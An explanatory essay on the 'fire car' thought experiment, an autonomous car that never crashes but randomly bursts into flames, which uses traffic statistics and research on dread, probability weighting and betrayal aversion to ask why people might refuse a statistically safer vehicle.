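# Why people refuse a statistically safer autonomous car: the spontaneous-combustion thought experiment and risk perception

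## The hypothetical car and what it isolates

An autonomous car drives itself with no human supervising, and a robotaxi is an autonomous car that passengers hire by the ride. The usual argument for autonomous cars is that people drive drunk, tired and distracted, and close to 40,000 people a year die on American roads. A machine that drove better could prevent most of those deaths, but people might still refuse to ride in it. Psychologists who study risk perception examine how people judge dangers and why they fear some far out of proportion to the deaths they cause. Lawyers and philosophers argue about which of those fears public policy should respect.

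The fire car is a thought experiment about an autonomous car that never crashes but has a small, random chance of bursting into flames and killing whoever is inside. If everyone switched to it, far fewer people would die than die on the roads now. Many people would still refuse to get in, and it is not obvious whether they would be making a mistake. The case has no known author or first publication, though a law professor in 1985 and a transport researcher in 2014 described similar cases.

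### What the case stipulates

Four conditions define the car:

- It never crashes. It hits nothing, and nothing hits it.
- It catches fire at random while carrying people. Nothing about the rider, the route, the weather or the car's upkeep alters the chance, and no warning comes beforehand.
- The fire kills everyone in the car and harms nobody outside it.
- Everyone knows the probability of dying this way, and the figure is correct.

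No real car could meet these conditions. In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2014) pointed out that even if every car on the road were flawless, they would still encounter deer, pedestrians and cyclists. A passenger car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour takes three seconds to stop, and nobody can predict everything that might happen in front of it in that time. Assuming a known probability is also unrealistic. By Goodall's figures, an automated car would have to cover 482 million kilometres without a fatal crash before anyone could be 99 per cent confident that it was safer than a human driver.

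The case is deliberately unrealistic so that each condition removes a respectable reason to refuse. Someone who would decline a ride in an ordinary prototype because it might run over a child, or because they distrust the maker's figures, must find another reason here or reject the stipulation. People often reject it without saying so. A person can be told that the probability is certain and still doubt it, so a refusal does not prove that they accepted the terms of the case.

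### The numbers

Baseline risk is the risk that a person already runs by travelling in human-driven cars. The figures for the United States come from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) puts the year's deaths at 39,254, over 3,294 billion miles of driving, which comes to 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose that a car covers 12,000 miles a year (a round assumption, which NHTSA does not supply). Then

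12,000 × 1.19 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 1 ÷ 7,000

or about one death a year for every 7,000 cars. Now set the fire car's death rate at a tenth of this, one death a year for every 70,000 cars. To get the national toll, multiply the probability of death per mile by the number of miles. The product is the number of expected deaths:

0.119 deaths per 100 million miles × 3,294 billion miles ≈ 3,900 deaths a year

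The assumption about mileage per car drops out of this second sum. It affects only how the risk looks to one owner.

| | Human-driven traffic, US, 2024 | Fire cars covering the same miles |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per 100 million miles | 1.19 | 0.119 |
| Deaths a year | 39,254 | about 3,900 |
| Cars per death each year, at 12,000 miles | 7,000 | 70,000 |
| Ten-mile trips per death | 8.4 million | 84 million |
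| Deaths of motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists and others outside vehicles | 14,781 | 0 |
| People injured | 2.42 million | 0 |

The right-hand column assumes that fire cars take over every mile, including those that people now cover by lorry and motorcycle. It also counts deaths rather than fires. A fire in a car carrying four people would kill all four, so fires would be somewhat rarer than one per 70,000 cars. Nobody could know in advance which 3,900 people would burn, but if the fires are independent of one another, the yearly total would rarely differ from the average by more than a hundred or two. About eleven people a day would die this way, compared with about 107 a day in crashes now.

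The row for injuries matters because a car that never crashes also injures nobody in a crash, and about sixty people were hurt on the roads in 2024 for every one who died. The case is usually about deaths, but comparing death tolls alone understates what the fire car offers.

The tenfold figure overstates the benefit to someone deciding whether to get in, because the road total includes pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. By NHTSA's count, 62 per cent of those who died in 2024, or 24,473 people, were inside a vehicle. That is one occupant death a year for about every 11,200 cars, again at 12,000 miles each. The fire car therefore cuts the danger to occupants by a factor of about six. This estimate is rough, since the miles include those of lorries and motorcycles, but six is more accurate than ten for somebody who cares only about the people in the car.

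Baseline risk also differs from person to person. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 2024 state death rates ranging from 0.59 per 100 million miles in Massachusetts to 1.82 in Mississippi. Even the Massachusetts rate is five times that of the fire car. Without the deaths in crashes that involved an alcohol-impaired driver, the 2024 national rate would still be 0.83, seven times the fire car's. Switching would therefore increase a driver's risk only if they were already more than about six times safer than average, counting only deaths inside the vehicle. Some drivers may be that safe, and many others may mistakenly believe they are.

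The baseline death rate is also falling. NHTSA estimates 36,640 traffic deaths for 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles, after fifteen consecutive quarters of decline. A fire car whose own death rate stayed the same would be about nine times safer than driving in 2025, instead of ten. The difference doesn't affect the argument, though it would if human driving kept improving for decades and the fire car did not.

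All of this compares the fire car with driving. For someone who would otherwise take the train or stay at home, riding in the fire car may well add risk, in which case refusing is justified by the risk alone. It is puzzling when someone refuses the fire car and then drives the same ten miles.

### Riding, buying and permitting

Refusing the fire car can mean refusing to ride in it, refusing to buy it, or opposing other people's use of it. Someone can hold any of these positions without the other two, and they differ a good deal in their drawbacks and in who bears them.

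A single ten-mile ride carries about a one in 84 million risk of death. Someone who declines it and drives instead accepts a larger risk of dying and bears most of the loss himself, though a human driver can also hit other people. Pedestrians, cyclists and others who were neither in a vehicle nor on a motorcycle accounted for 8,553 traffic deaths in 2024.

Buying is a longer commitment. Over ten years and 120,000 miles, the fire car's risk adds up to about one in 7,000, which is easier to picture than one in 84 million, and the owner may be accepting it for a spouse and children as well. Sales figures would be poor evidence of fear, since people might also decline to buy because of the price or because they like driving.

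People who oppose allowing the car would take the choice away from others who would gladly ride in it. If everyone would otherwise have switched, a ban would lead to about 35,000 more deaths a year, and most of those killed would have had no say in the ban.

There is good evidence that people answer these questions differently. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six studies on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, about cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save more people. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred a car for themselves that always protects its passengers. They also disapproved of laws requiring the self-sacrificing design, and were less willing to buy a car under such a law.

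That pattern does not carry over directly to the fire car. The participants had a conflict of interest, because a neighbour's self-sacrificing car protects them when they are on foot, while their own puts them in danger. The fire car involves no such conflict, since the average buyer's risk falls along with everybody else's. The explanation that fits these studies therefore does not explain why someone would accept the fire car for others but refuse to ride in it. The legal question in the studies was also about compulsion, and a person can oppose a law that forces people into fire cars and still think it wrong to ban them.

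People can oppose allowing a technology even when it would save far more lives than it takes. In *Trolleys, Risk and Consequences*, an essay on the ethics of testing self-driving cars, Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's, recalls asking a friend whether 100 deaths during testing would be acceptable if the finished cars saved a million people. The friend said clearly that they would not. This is only one person's answer, but he turned down ten thousand lives saved for each life lost, whereas the fire car saves a net nine for each person who burns. A better ratio would probably not have changed his mind. He may have minded that the people at risk in a road test include bystanders who never agreed to it, and that the benefit goes mostly to others, years later. In the fire car, the people at risk are the riders, who benefit from the first trip.

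### The evil deity and the frightening risk

The law professor Guido Calabresi asked his first-year students a related question, which he published in *Ideals, Beliefs, Attitudes, and the Law* (1985) and which is reproduced in Futility Closet's *The Evil Deity*. A deity offers the president a gift that will make life more pleasant. It can be anything, noble or greedy, except that it "cannot save lives". In exchange, the deity will pick a thousand young men and women at random every year to die horribly. The question shocked the students, and almost all of them said no. Calabresi then asked how the gift differed from the automobile, which at the time killed about 55,000 people a year.

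His students were in effect refusing a bargain that would take one fifty-fifth as many lives as the one they had grown up with. The fire car is offered to people who have already accepted the worse bargain. They lose 39,000 lives a year, and with the fire car they would lose 3,900, all in random fires. Refusing the deity's offer means giving up some convenience, while refusing the fire car means that more people die. The obvious principle behind the students' answer, that one does not trade lives for pleasure, therefore supports accepting the fire car.

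The contrast is weaker than it sounds, because Calabresi adds that he later drops the rule against saving lives. A deity who took a thousand people a year and saved ten thousand would be offering nearly the same exchange as the fire car. But the deity is evil and picks his victims, who may include people who had no use for the gift. The fires are not aimed at anyone, and they kill only people who chose to travel in the car or whose parents put them there. Someone could consistently refuse to hand victims to a murderer, however many lives he saved in return, and still ride in the car.

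Goodall came closer to the fire car in one sentence of his reply to nine objections to the study of ethics for automated vehicles. The last objection, which he thought perhaps the strongest, was that the cars' overall benefits outweigh the harm an unethical car might do, so anything that delays their adoption leads to more deaths. He replied that the benefits were still speculative and that, as the philosopher Patrick Lin had pointed out, safety might improve for one group but worsen for another, such as cyclists. He also observed that society does not simply count deaths. People tend to overrate the risk of a nuclear meltdown and underrate that of traffic, so they might reject a net gain in safety that came with an especially frightening risk.

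In the fire car example, cyclists no longer die and the figures are certain by stipulation, so the first two replies don't apply and only the frightening risk remains. Goodall offered no experiment to support his prediction of what society would do, and the prediction leaves open whether society would be right. But he also concluded that cars have to behave acceptably for the public to trust them. That should concern even someone who thinks only the death toll matters, because a car can't save lives if people won't ride in it.

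### What changes besides the number

The fire car differs from an ordinary car in several ways besides its death rate. If the death rate were the only difference, it would be hard to see why anyone should refuse it.

Control is the most obvious difference. According to NHTSA, 30 per cent of road deaths in 2024 involved an alcohol-impaired driver and 29 per cent involved speeding. Of the passenger-vehicle occupants who died and whose seat belt use was known, 48 per cent were not wearing one. Drivers can stay sober, slow down and buckle up, and have some reason to think this helps. A rider in the fire car can reduce the risk only by travelling less. But the difference is smaller than it looks, because pedestrians and passengers in other people's cars already have little control over the danger.

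The fire also comes, by definition, without warning, while a driver sometimes has a second to brake or swerve before a crash. Burning alive in a closed car is horrible to imagine, and that dread alone may account for much of the refusal.

The hypothetical car also changes the cause of death. People can usually explain a crash by pointing to something like a wet road or another driver looking at a phone. They can then draw a lesson from it or tell themselves that they would have acted differently. A random fire gives them no such explanation, except perhaps a manufacturing fault.

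As Templeton describes them, law and insurance compensate for deaths that fall within the normal risks of prudent driving and punish only people who expose others to unusually high risk. By that standard, the maker of the fire car has a strong defence, because the car lowered everybody's risk. A bereaved family might still blame the company, since there was no driver and the company sold the car knowing to within a few per cent how many customers it would kill each year. Templeton's impression is that people would rather be killed by a drunk than by a robot. He gives no data, but if he is right, people care about who or what kills them as well as their odds of dying.

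The last difference is who dies. At present, 38 per cent of road deaths occur outside vehicles, among people who may have gained nothing from the trip that killed them. The fire car kills only its occupants. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a hypothetical in which total deaths halve but pedestrian deaths double, a problem the fire car avoids. Templeton thinks people object much more strongly to a tragedy when the victim is an uninvolved bystander. If that were the main influence on their judgement, they would find the fire car easier to accept than the cars they drive now.

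Because all these features change together, a refusal alone does not show which of them the person minds. Researchers could find out by holding the death rate at one in 70,000 and changing one feature at a time. In one version, the same number of deaths come from ordinary collisions in an autonomous car that otherwise drives perfectly. Someone who accepts that car but refuses the fire car is not objecting to automation as such. In a second version, a human drives and the random fires remain, which tests how much of the resistance depends on the missing driver. In a third, death is instant and painless instead of by fire, which tests how many of the people who refused would now accept the car.

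## Why a random fire frightens more than a crash

Psychologists have compared risks in this way since the 1970s, though they used real hazards such as aeroplanes, handguns and X-rays instead of variations on one car. An ordinary car crash is a mundane risk, which means it is familiar and arouses little fear for its size. A dread risk feels uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and frightening, whatever its probability. The fire car fits only part of that description, though it looks like an obvious dread risk.

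### Voluntary and involuntary risks

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much danger Americans would accept for a given benefit. He assumed that society had already reached a tolerable balance of risk and benefit by trial and error, so he could infer what people accepted from the death rate of an established technology. When he plotted risk against estimated benefit, the activities seemed to fall on two curves. He inferred from the gap between them that the public would accept risks roughly 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as living with electric power.

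On that view, it would matter a great deal whether people chose the fire car or had it forced on them. But the thousandfold figure is shaky. Starr had proposed that acceptable risk rises with the third power of benefit. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to the same data and got a power of 1.8 for the voluntary activities and about six for the involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so no single ratio separates them. The involuntary curve had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily on the benefit axis. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk seem to matter, but they objected to putting a number on the effect.

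Another of the four points was motor vehicles, which Starr counted as an involuntary risk. *Risk within Reason*, an essay on how society manages risks to health and safety, puts cars among the voluntary risks that get too little attention. Both views are defensible. People choose to drive, but many couldn't get to work otherwise, and nobody chooses to encounter drunk drivers. If Starr was right, Americans already accepted cars under the stricter of his two standards. A fire car a tenth as deadly should easily meet that standard, so his distinction doesn't explain why anyone would refuse it.

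### Thirty hazards and nine scales

In 1978, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues asked 76 people, members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands, to judge thirty activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study almost unchanged with 75 Americans they had recruited online in 2013.

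One group of participants ranks the thirty items by the risk of dying from them, gives the safest a score of 10 and scores the rest in proportion, so an item they consider five times as dangerous gets 50. A second group does the same for benefits. Everyone then says whether each risk is acceptable and, if it isn't, how many times safer the activity would have to be. Finally, they rate every item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or delayed, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how well skill or care can prevent death, how new the risk is, whether it kills people singly or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or instinctively dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

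The researchers average these ratings over the participants, which gives each of the thirty hazards a score on each of nine characteristics. Many of the characteristics are correlated. For instance, people tend to dread the hazards they think they can't control. Factor analysis, a statistical method for replacing many correlated measures with a few underlying ones, reduces the nine characteristics to two factors. Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 team, called them dread risk and unknown risk, and his review *Perception of risk* (1987) made them famous with a map of 81 hazards. In the 2013 data, unfamiliarity accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in the ratings and dread for 37 per cent. The dread factor drew mainly on gut-level fear, lack of control and deaths in large numbers, and less on fatality and involuntariness. The unfamiliarity factor drew mainly on how new, delayed and poorly understood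 a risk was.

The table below shows the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave the three real technologies. The participants did not rate the fire car, so its column is a guess based on the thought experiment's description.

| | Motor vehicles | Commercial aviation | Nuclear power | Fire car (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (1 = none, 7 = full) | 4.4 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1 |
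| Gut-level dread (7 = most) | 2.6 | 4.5 | 5.3 | probably high |
| Deaths at one time (1 = singly, 7 = many) | 4.1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | low |
| Likelihood that a mishap kills (7 = certain) | 4.7 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 7 |
| Involuntariness (7 = involuntary) | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.1 | low for a willing rider |
| Age of the risk (1 = new, 7 = old) | 5.7 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1 at first |
| Perceived risk of dying (safest item = 10) | 50 | 34 | 64 | unknown |

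The fire car has extreme forms of three of the five features that make up the dread factor: no control, certain death and, presumably, gut-level fear. It lacks the other two, because the rider chooses it and each fire kills only one carload of people. It is new but otherwise fairly familiar, since death is immediate and everyone knows the rate. On Slovic's map, it is probably closest to the airliner rather than the reactor. Millions of people fly even though commercial aviation had the second-highest dread score of the thirty items in 2013.

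Participants dreaded aeroplanes much more than cars, even though they rated the risk of dying higher for motor vehicles (50) than for commercial aviation (34). So someone might dread the fire car without misjudging how likely it is to kill them.

Participants who had scored risks said on average that motor vehicles would have to be 7.9 times safer to be acceptable, and those who had scored benefits said 4.7 times. The fire car is ten times safer if you count all road deaths, which would satisfy both groups. It is about six times safer if you count only deaths inside vehicles, which would satisfy only the benefits group. A typical participant who still refused the car would be objecting to something other than the amount of risk.

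Research on car defects comes closer to this case. Slovic, MacGregor and Kraus (1987), in *Perception of Risk from Automobile Safety Defects*, asked people to rate the kinds of defects that lead to recalls. Two factors again summed up the ratings, this time how uncontrollable the damage would be and how well the manufacturer could have foreseen the defect. A defect's scores on these factors were closely associated with how risky people thought it was, whether they would buy from the same company again, and how many owners had complied with the recall. In his review, Slovic singled out a fuel tank that ruptures on impact and can burn the people inside, which stood apart from other defects much as nuclear power stands apart from other technologies. The fire car would get the highest possible score on both factors, since nobody can stop the fire and the maker knows the rate in advance. Foreseeability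 matters partly because it makes the harm feel like a betrayal, which is a different objection from dread.

### Averages and individuals

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has repeatedly criticised the two-factor explanation. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he put the share of variance the factors explain in the raw data at only about 20 per cent. The famous studies often reported 60 per cent or more because they used averages. As he argued in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002), averaging removes errors and individual differences, so a simple model fits the averaged data much better than it fits any actual person. In Slovic's own data, the correlation between dread and perceived riskiness was 0.68 across averaged hazards, but averaged only 0.19 across individuals judging the same hazard.

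Sjöberg also suspected that people dread something because they think it is dangerous, rather than the reverse, and correlations can't settle which comes first. In *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), he concluded that novelty and dread do little to explain perceived risk, though he thought researchers had measured dread badly. Fox-Glassman and Weber's analysis gives him some support. Once they had allowed for the other characteristics, neither dread nor severity predicted perceived risk, and people rated controllable hazards as more dangerous. But estimates from thirty hazards and nine overlapping scales are too unstable to conclude that control makes people afraid.

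The best reply is that the critics had changed two things at once. Willis, DeKay and colleagues, including Fischhoff, pointed out in *Aggregate, Disaggregate, and Hybrid Analyses of Ecological Risk Perceptions* (2005) that the original studies examined why people find one hazard riskier than another, whereas the critics took a single hazard and asked why some people find it riskier than others do. Suppose everyone dreads reactors more than bicycles. Dread could then explain very well why reactors seem more dangerous without explaining why one woman worries about reactors more than her neighbour does.

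To separate the two changes, researchers have to analyse each person's answers individually while still comparing hazards. Willis and colleagues describe a 1988 experiment in which Kraus and Slovic did this. With averaged data, seven characteristics explained a median of 94 per cent of the variance in riskiness. When they analysed each of the 96 participants separately, the median fell to 69 per cent, which is still far above 20 per cent. The test favoured the model, however, because the hazards had no names and participants had little to go on except the characteristics. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, used more traditional hazards in Santiago, Chile. They found that averaging raised the explained variance and comparing people instead of hazards lowered it, by about the same amount.

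Dread explains fairly well why a random fire seems worse than a crash to people in general, but it doesn't explain well why one person refuses to ride in the fire car and another gets in.

People who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) don't generally think the roads are safe either. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, sorted 5,255 American survey respondents into four groups by their attitudes to AI. The more worried a group was about AI, the more serious it thought hazards such as speeding and drunk driving were. Whether people expected AI to drive better than humans depended on trust, not on how worried they were.

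### Feeling and probability

The rating studies treat risk as something people judge. In the 2001 review *Risk as Feelings*, George Loewenstein and three colleagues argued that people also react to danger with immediate emotion, which often decides what they do when it conflicts with their judgement. The emotion depends on how vividly they can picture the outcome and very little on its probability. Someone can imagine the same burning car whether the odds of a fire are one in 70 or one in 70,000.

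Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee tested this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, also published in 2001. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or a chance of a short, painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance was 1 per cent, the median answer was $1 for the money and $7 for the shock. When it was 99 per cent, the answers were $18 and $10. A 99-fold increase in probability therefore raised the median payment eighteenfold for the money, but by less than half for the shock.

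The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect. Sjöberg had similarly concluded from survey data that once the chance of an accident passes a quite low threshold, people care about how bad it would be, not how likely it is. If people treat the fire as those participants treated the shock, cutting its rate from one in 70,000 to one in 700,000 would win over hardly anyone.

Peter McGraw, Eldar Shafir and Alexander Todorov, however, argued in 2010 for a less emotional explanation of the shock experiment, in which the important difference was between money and everything else. People know how to multiply $20 by 1 per cent but not a shock, so they price the shock without much calculation even if it doesn't frighten them. The same difficulty would apply to death by fire and death in a crash, since neither is a sum of money, but someone comparing the two only has to notice which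 chance is smaller.

### How much a small chance counts

In 1992 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed a formula for how people treat probabilities when they choose between gambles. A person who simply calculated would multiply how bad an outcome is by its probability. In their theory, cumulative prospect theory, people multiply it instead by a decision weight, which is how much the chance counts in their choice. For a loss with probability p, the weight is

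w(p) = p^γ ÷ [p^γ + (1 − p)^γ]^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. With lower values, small chances count for more than they should and large ones for less. Their estimate of γ for losses was 0.69. Taking one in 7,000 as the yearly risk of death in a human-driven car and one in 70,000 as the risk in the fire car, the formula gives:

| | Probability | Decision weight | Counts as if it were |
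|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven car | 0.000143 | 0.0022 | 1 in 450 |
| Fire car | 0.0000143 | 0.00045 | 1 in 2,200 |

When p is this small, the formula's denominator is almost exactly 1, so the weight is close to p^0.69. A tenfold cut in risk therefore cuts the weight by a factor of 10^0.69, or about 4.9. The formula inflates the risk of fire about 32-fold and the risk of driving only about 16-fold, which roughly halves the fire car's advantage.

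The fire car is still the better choice, and would be with any other value of γ that gives larger chances more weight than smaller ones. Overweighting small chances can't by itself make a person prefer the larger chance of the same outcome. Someone using these weights would refuse the fire car and drive instead only if they thought dying in the fire was more than 4.9 times as bad as dying in a crash. If they count only deaths inside vehicles, comparing one in 11,200 with one in 70,000, the fire would have to be about 3.5 times as bad.

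These results extrapolate the formula far beyond its data. Tversky and Kahneman fitted it to 25 graduate students' choices about money, with no chance smaller than one in a hundred. They had warned in their original 1979 paper that people either ignore very unlikely events or exaggerate them. That makes refusal easier to understand, because a driver who has gone years without a crash might treat the chance of one as zero and still think hard about the fire.

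The value of γ might also differ between kinds of death, as the shock experiment suggests. If γ stays at 0.69 for crashes but falls to about 0.55 for fires, the two weights become equal, and below that the fire gets more weight. This change is modest compared with the much flatter curve needed to fit the prices people gave for avoiding the shock. But in that case, people would be refusing the car because of a special horror of fire, not because they generally overweight small chances.

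### The price of a dreaded death

Economists have tried to measure how much worse people consider a dreaded death, because governments need to know whether to spend more on preventing some deaths than others. The most useful comparison for the fire car comes from a British study, *Public Perceptions of Risk and Preference-Based Values of Safety* (2002). Susan Chilton and colleagues asked members of the public to choose between programmes that would prevent deaths on the roads, on the railways, in fires at home and in fires in public places. They used the answers to work out how much people valued preventing a death in one setting relative to another.

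People valued preventing a fire death slightly less than preventing a road death, although the dread ratings would suggest a much higher value. With a road death set at 1, the value was almost exactly 1 for rail, a little under 1 for fires in public places, and about 0.9 for fires at home.

One likely reason is that people considered their own risk. Most are more likely to die on the road than in a fire, so they value a road programme more, and this can cancel out the extra horror of burning. Chilton and colleagues tried to separate the two influences in a later paper, *Dread Risks* (2006), and found that a low baseline risk could offset dread. People may also think they can prevent a fire at home by being careful. Finally, people can rate a death as dreadful without making a trade-off, but choosing to prevent a fire death means leaving a road death unprevented.

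The first two reasons don't apply to the fire car. Its riders know their chance of burning and can do nothing to lower it, so a ratio of 0.9 probably understates how much worse they would consider this death. But the ratio would have to be about four times as high to make refusal worthwhile, even on the occupant figures, and other attempts to put a value on dread have not found premiums that large. In 1995 Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes found that people valued safety on the London Underground, where passengers have little control, about 50 per cent more highly than safety on the roads. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has used double the usual value for deaths from cancer, reasoning that people especially dread it. Even people who considered a fire death twice as bad as a crash death, and who also overweighted small chances in the way the formula predicts, should prefer the fire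 car.

These figures are averages, so someone with an unusually strong fear of burning could refuse the car without being inconsistent. They also come from people thinking calmly about public programmes, which is quite different from getting into the car.

### Driving instead of flying after September 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many frightened Americans stopped flying for a time, and some drove instead. In *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004), the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the average for the same months in the previous five years. He estimated that 353 more people had died on the roads because they avoided flying, more than the number of passengers killed on the four hijacked planes. In a 2006 paper, he extended the period to twelve months and raised the estimate to about 1,500.

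Flying would have been safer for most of the people who drove instead after September 11. Road safety researchers Michael Sivak and Michael Flannagan calculated in 2003 that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month to make flying as dangerous as driving. Few people can have expected them that often. But avoiding planes in October 2001 was easier to defend than refusing the fire car would be, because nobody knew then how many more attacks were coming, whereas the passenger in the fire car knows the risk exactly.

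Later researchers disagreed about how many people died and why. Garrick Blalock, Vrinda Kadiyali and Daniel Simon (2009) controlled for factors such as weather and the economy, and attributed as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks. The same year, Jenny Su and colleagues found little sign of a national rise in driving or in deaths beyond existing trends. They found more fatal crashes in the Northeast, the region nearest to the attacks, and more offences involving alcohol and drugs, and suggested that stress had made people drive worse. If so, Gigerenzer's account has a serious problem, because people who crashed under stress may never have planned to fly.

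Wolfgang Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer answered in 2012 by comparing regions. Deaths had risen most where driving had risen most. Being close to New York explained part of the increase in driving, but the number of highway miles and registered cars per inhabitant explained more. This supports the idea that people drove to avoid flying, though it doesn't show that fear was their only reason, since new security checks had also made short flights slower and more tiresome.

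The reaction isn't universal, either. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed about 190 people in March 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains for a while, but Alejandro López-Rousseau (2005) found no increase in driving or in road deaths. People who avoided trains may have stayed at home or taken the bus. Fear of one kind of transport leads to more deaths only if people switch to a more dangerous kind.

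Gigerenzer estimated that the excess road deaths in the United States after the September 11 attacks lasted about a year, and then people went back to flying. No further hijacking had occurred to renew their fear. If cars that spontaneously catch fire were everywhere, people would burn to death every day, and each fire could renew the fear. But the public might also get used to the fires, as it has to crashes.

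## Harm from a machine that was meant to protect

People can get used to a new way of dying and still resent what causes it. The main reason to ride in the fire car is that it is safer than driving, so each fire kills people who chose the car at least partly for safety. Betrayal aversion is people's extra reluctance to accept harm from something that was supposed to protect them. To an observer it looks much like dread, but experiments can separate the two.

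### The airbag and the smoke alarm

In 2003 the decision researchers Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015) gives the risks. With the first airbag, a driver had a 2 per cent risk of dying in a serious accident. With the second, the risk was 1 per cent, plus a 0.01 per cent risk that the airbag would come out so hard that it killed someone who would otherwise have survived. The second airbag's total risk was therefore 1.01 per cent, about half that of the first. More than two-thirds of participants chose the more dangerous car.

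The participants had understood the numbers. When asked simply to choose between a 2 per cent risk and a 1.01 per cent risk, people chose the smaller one. Newsday described another control in which the extra 0.01 per cent came from factors other than the airbag, and most people then chose the safer car.

Koehler and Gershoff also asked the question about vaccines and smoke alarms. The smoke alarm version, which The Skeptical OB's *Vaccination and betrayal aversion* (2011) quotes at length, is the closest to the fire car. One apartment has an alarm that leaves its occupants a 2 per cent chance of dying in a fire at night. The alarm in the other apartment cuts this to 1 per cent, but its wiring sometimes starts electrical fires, which add a further 0.01 per cent chance of death. Most people again chose the more dangerous apartment. They minded that the alarm might start the fire. A horror of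 fire can't explain the choice, because the victims burn in either apartment.

This is an extreme preference. Suppose someone thinks that being killed by the airbag is w times as bad as being killed by the crash. The car with the 2 per cent risk is the better choice only if

2 < 1 + 0.01w

which means that w has to be more than 100. For the fire car, w would need to be only six to ten, though that is still far more than the studies of dread found. If people really counted betrayal a hundredfold, they would have a consistent reason to refuse the fire car, and would still have one if it were fifty times safer than driving.

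Probably no one holds such a value, because the preference weakens too easily. Koehler and Gershoff (2011), in *Safety First?*, ran five further studies and found that more people chose the safer product when they saw positive imagery or a visual display of the risks. A diagram wouldn't change the mind of someone who thought one kind of death a hundred times worse than another. More probably, people reject any option that carries a risk of betrayal, which is probability neglect again. In that case, showing people the two risks clearly might persuade more of them than making the fires rarer would.

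The 2011 studies also found that people objected less when the betrayal was an omission instead of an action. An ordinary autonomous car that doesn't brake in time is more like an alarm that stays silent during a fire, which is an omission, whereas the fire car is like an alarm that starts one. People also objected less when they were choosing for somebody else, which may be why a person would let others ride in the fire car but not get in.

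### Whether a car can betray anyone

Koehler and Gershoff argue that betrayal aversion can be rational. In a passage that The Skeptical OB reproduces, they say that a betrayal does damage beyond the immediate injury, including an emotional toll and harm to the social order, so a rational person could accept "a small increased risk of death" to avoid being betrayed.

That is a fair defence of some refusals, but only if the added risk is small. Choosing the worse airbag doubles the risk, and driving instead of riding in the fire car raises it far more. One buyer's refusal also does almost nothing to preserve public trust in carmakers, while the buyer bears all the extra danger. For a country, the damage to trust might be large, since people who stop trusting safety devices may also stop using vaccines and seat belts. But keeping the fire car off the roads would be justified only if the loss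 of trust did as much harm as about 35,000 deaths a year. The emotional toll is also a reason to allow the car, because far more families lose someone on the road now than would lose someone to a fire.

People would probably still feel betrayed by the fire car even though its maker announces the death rate in advance and keeps to it, and so arguably betrays nobody. The people who rejected the safer airbag also knew the exact figure.

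The product's purpose may matter more. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) describes an earlier experiment by Koehler and Gershoff, in which undergraduates awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm had caused a house fire than when a defective refrigerator had. A car is somewhere between the two. Most people buy one to get to work, but companies promote autonomous cars as safer than human drivers, and a buyer who hears this often enough might come to think of the car as a safety device. A fire would then seem a worse breach of trust than the same fire in a car sold for its comfort.

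Rachlinski and Wistrich use the Boeing 737 Max as an example of a machine that betrayed people. Its safety software malfunctioned and forced a jet into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. But the anger that followed is weak evidence about the spontaneously combusting car, because the pilots were fighting a system that acted on wrong information about what the plane was doing, and nobody had told the passengers about the risk.

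Independent evidence for betrayal aversion mostly concerns betrayal by people rather than by products. Economists study it with a trust game, in which an investor either keeps a sure sum or lets a second player decide whether to share a larger one fairly. They then replace the second player with a lottery that has the same odds. *Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) found that people in six countries, including Oman and the United States, were less willing to take the risk when it came from another person than when it came from chance. But *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) cites several studies by the same two researchers in which participants took more risks on people than on gambles.

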